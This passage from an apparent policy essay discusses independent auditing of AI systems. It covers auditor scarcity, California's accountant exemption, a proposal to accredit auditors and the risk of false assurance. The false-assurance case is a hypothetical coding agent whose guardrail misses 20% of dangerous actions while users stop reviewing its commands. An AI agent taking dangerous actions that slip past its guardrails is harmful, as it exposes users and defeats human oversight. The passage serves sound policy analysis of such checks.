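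Evaluators are already scarce, and independence rules can further reduce the number available. If 30 organisations can do the work and a ban on business ties excludes 20 of them, the other ten have to serve every developer and could raise their prices or rush. To make it easier for accountants to take part, California exempts licensed ones from some of the registry's requirements if they meet certain conditions. Accountants know how to check records and manage conflicts of interest, but many would need outside help to judge whether an agent had permission to force-push.

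Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors and creating a body to audit them, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. They would also protect researchers from legal action for testing products in good faith. This could encourage testing by universities and others that developers neither choose nor pay, at little public cost.

The most serious danger is false assurance. Suppose an auditor verifies that a filter misses 3% of English requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer advertises an "independently audited" product. A customer who thinks the audit covered the coding agent may stop reviewing the agent's commands. If the agent's own guardrail misses 20% of dangerous actions, an accurate audit has made that customer less safe. An audit report can reduce this risk by stating the miss rate, the kind of violation and the excluded actions in the same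 sentence, and a law could require advertisements to do the same.

Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the mandatory audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factories kept buying them because one that didn't could lose its water and electricity. An AI law that requires audits without changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could also keep audits going that aren't useful. If legislators can make only one reform at first, rechecking a random sample of completed audits is a sensible start, because it would show how often the auditors are wrong and whether the more expensive changes are necessary.
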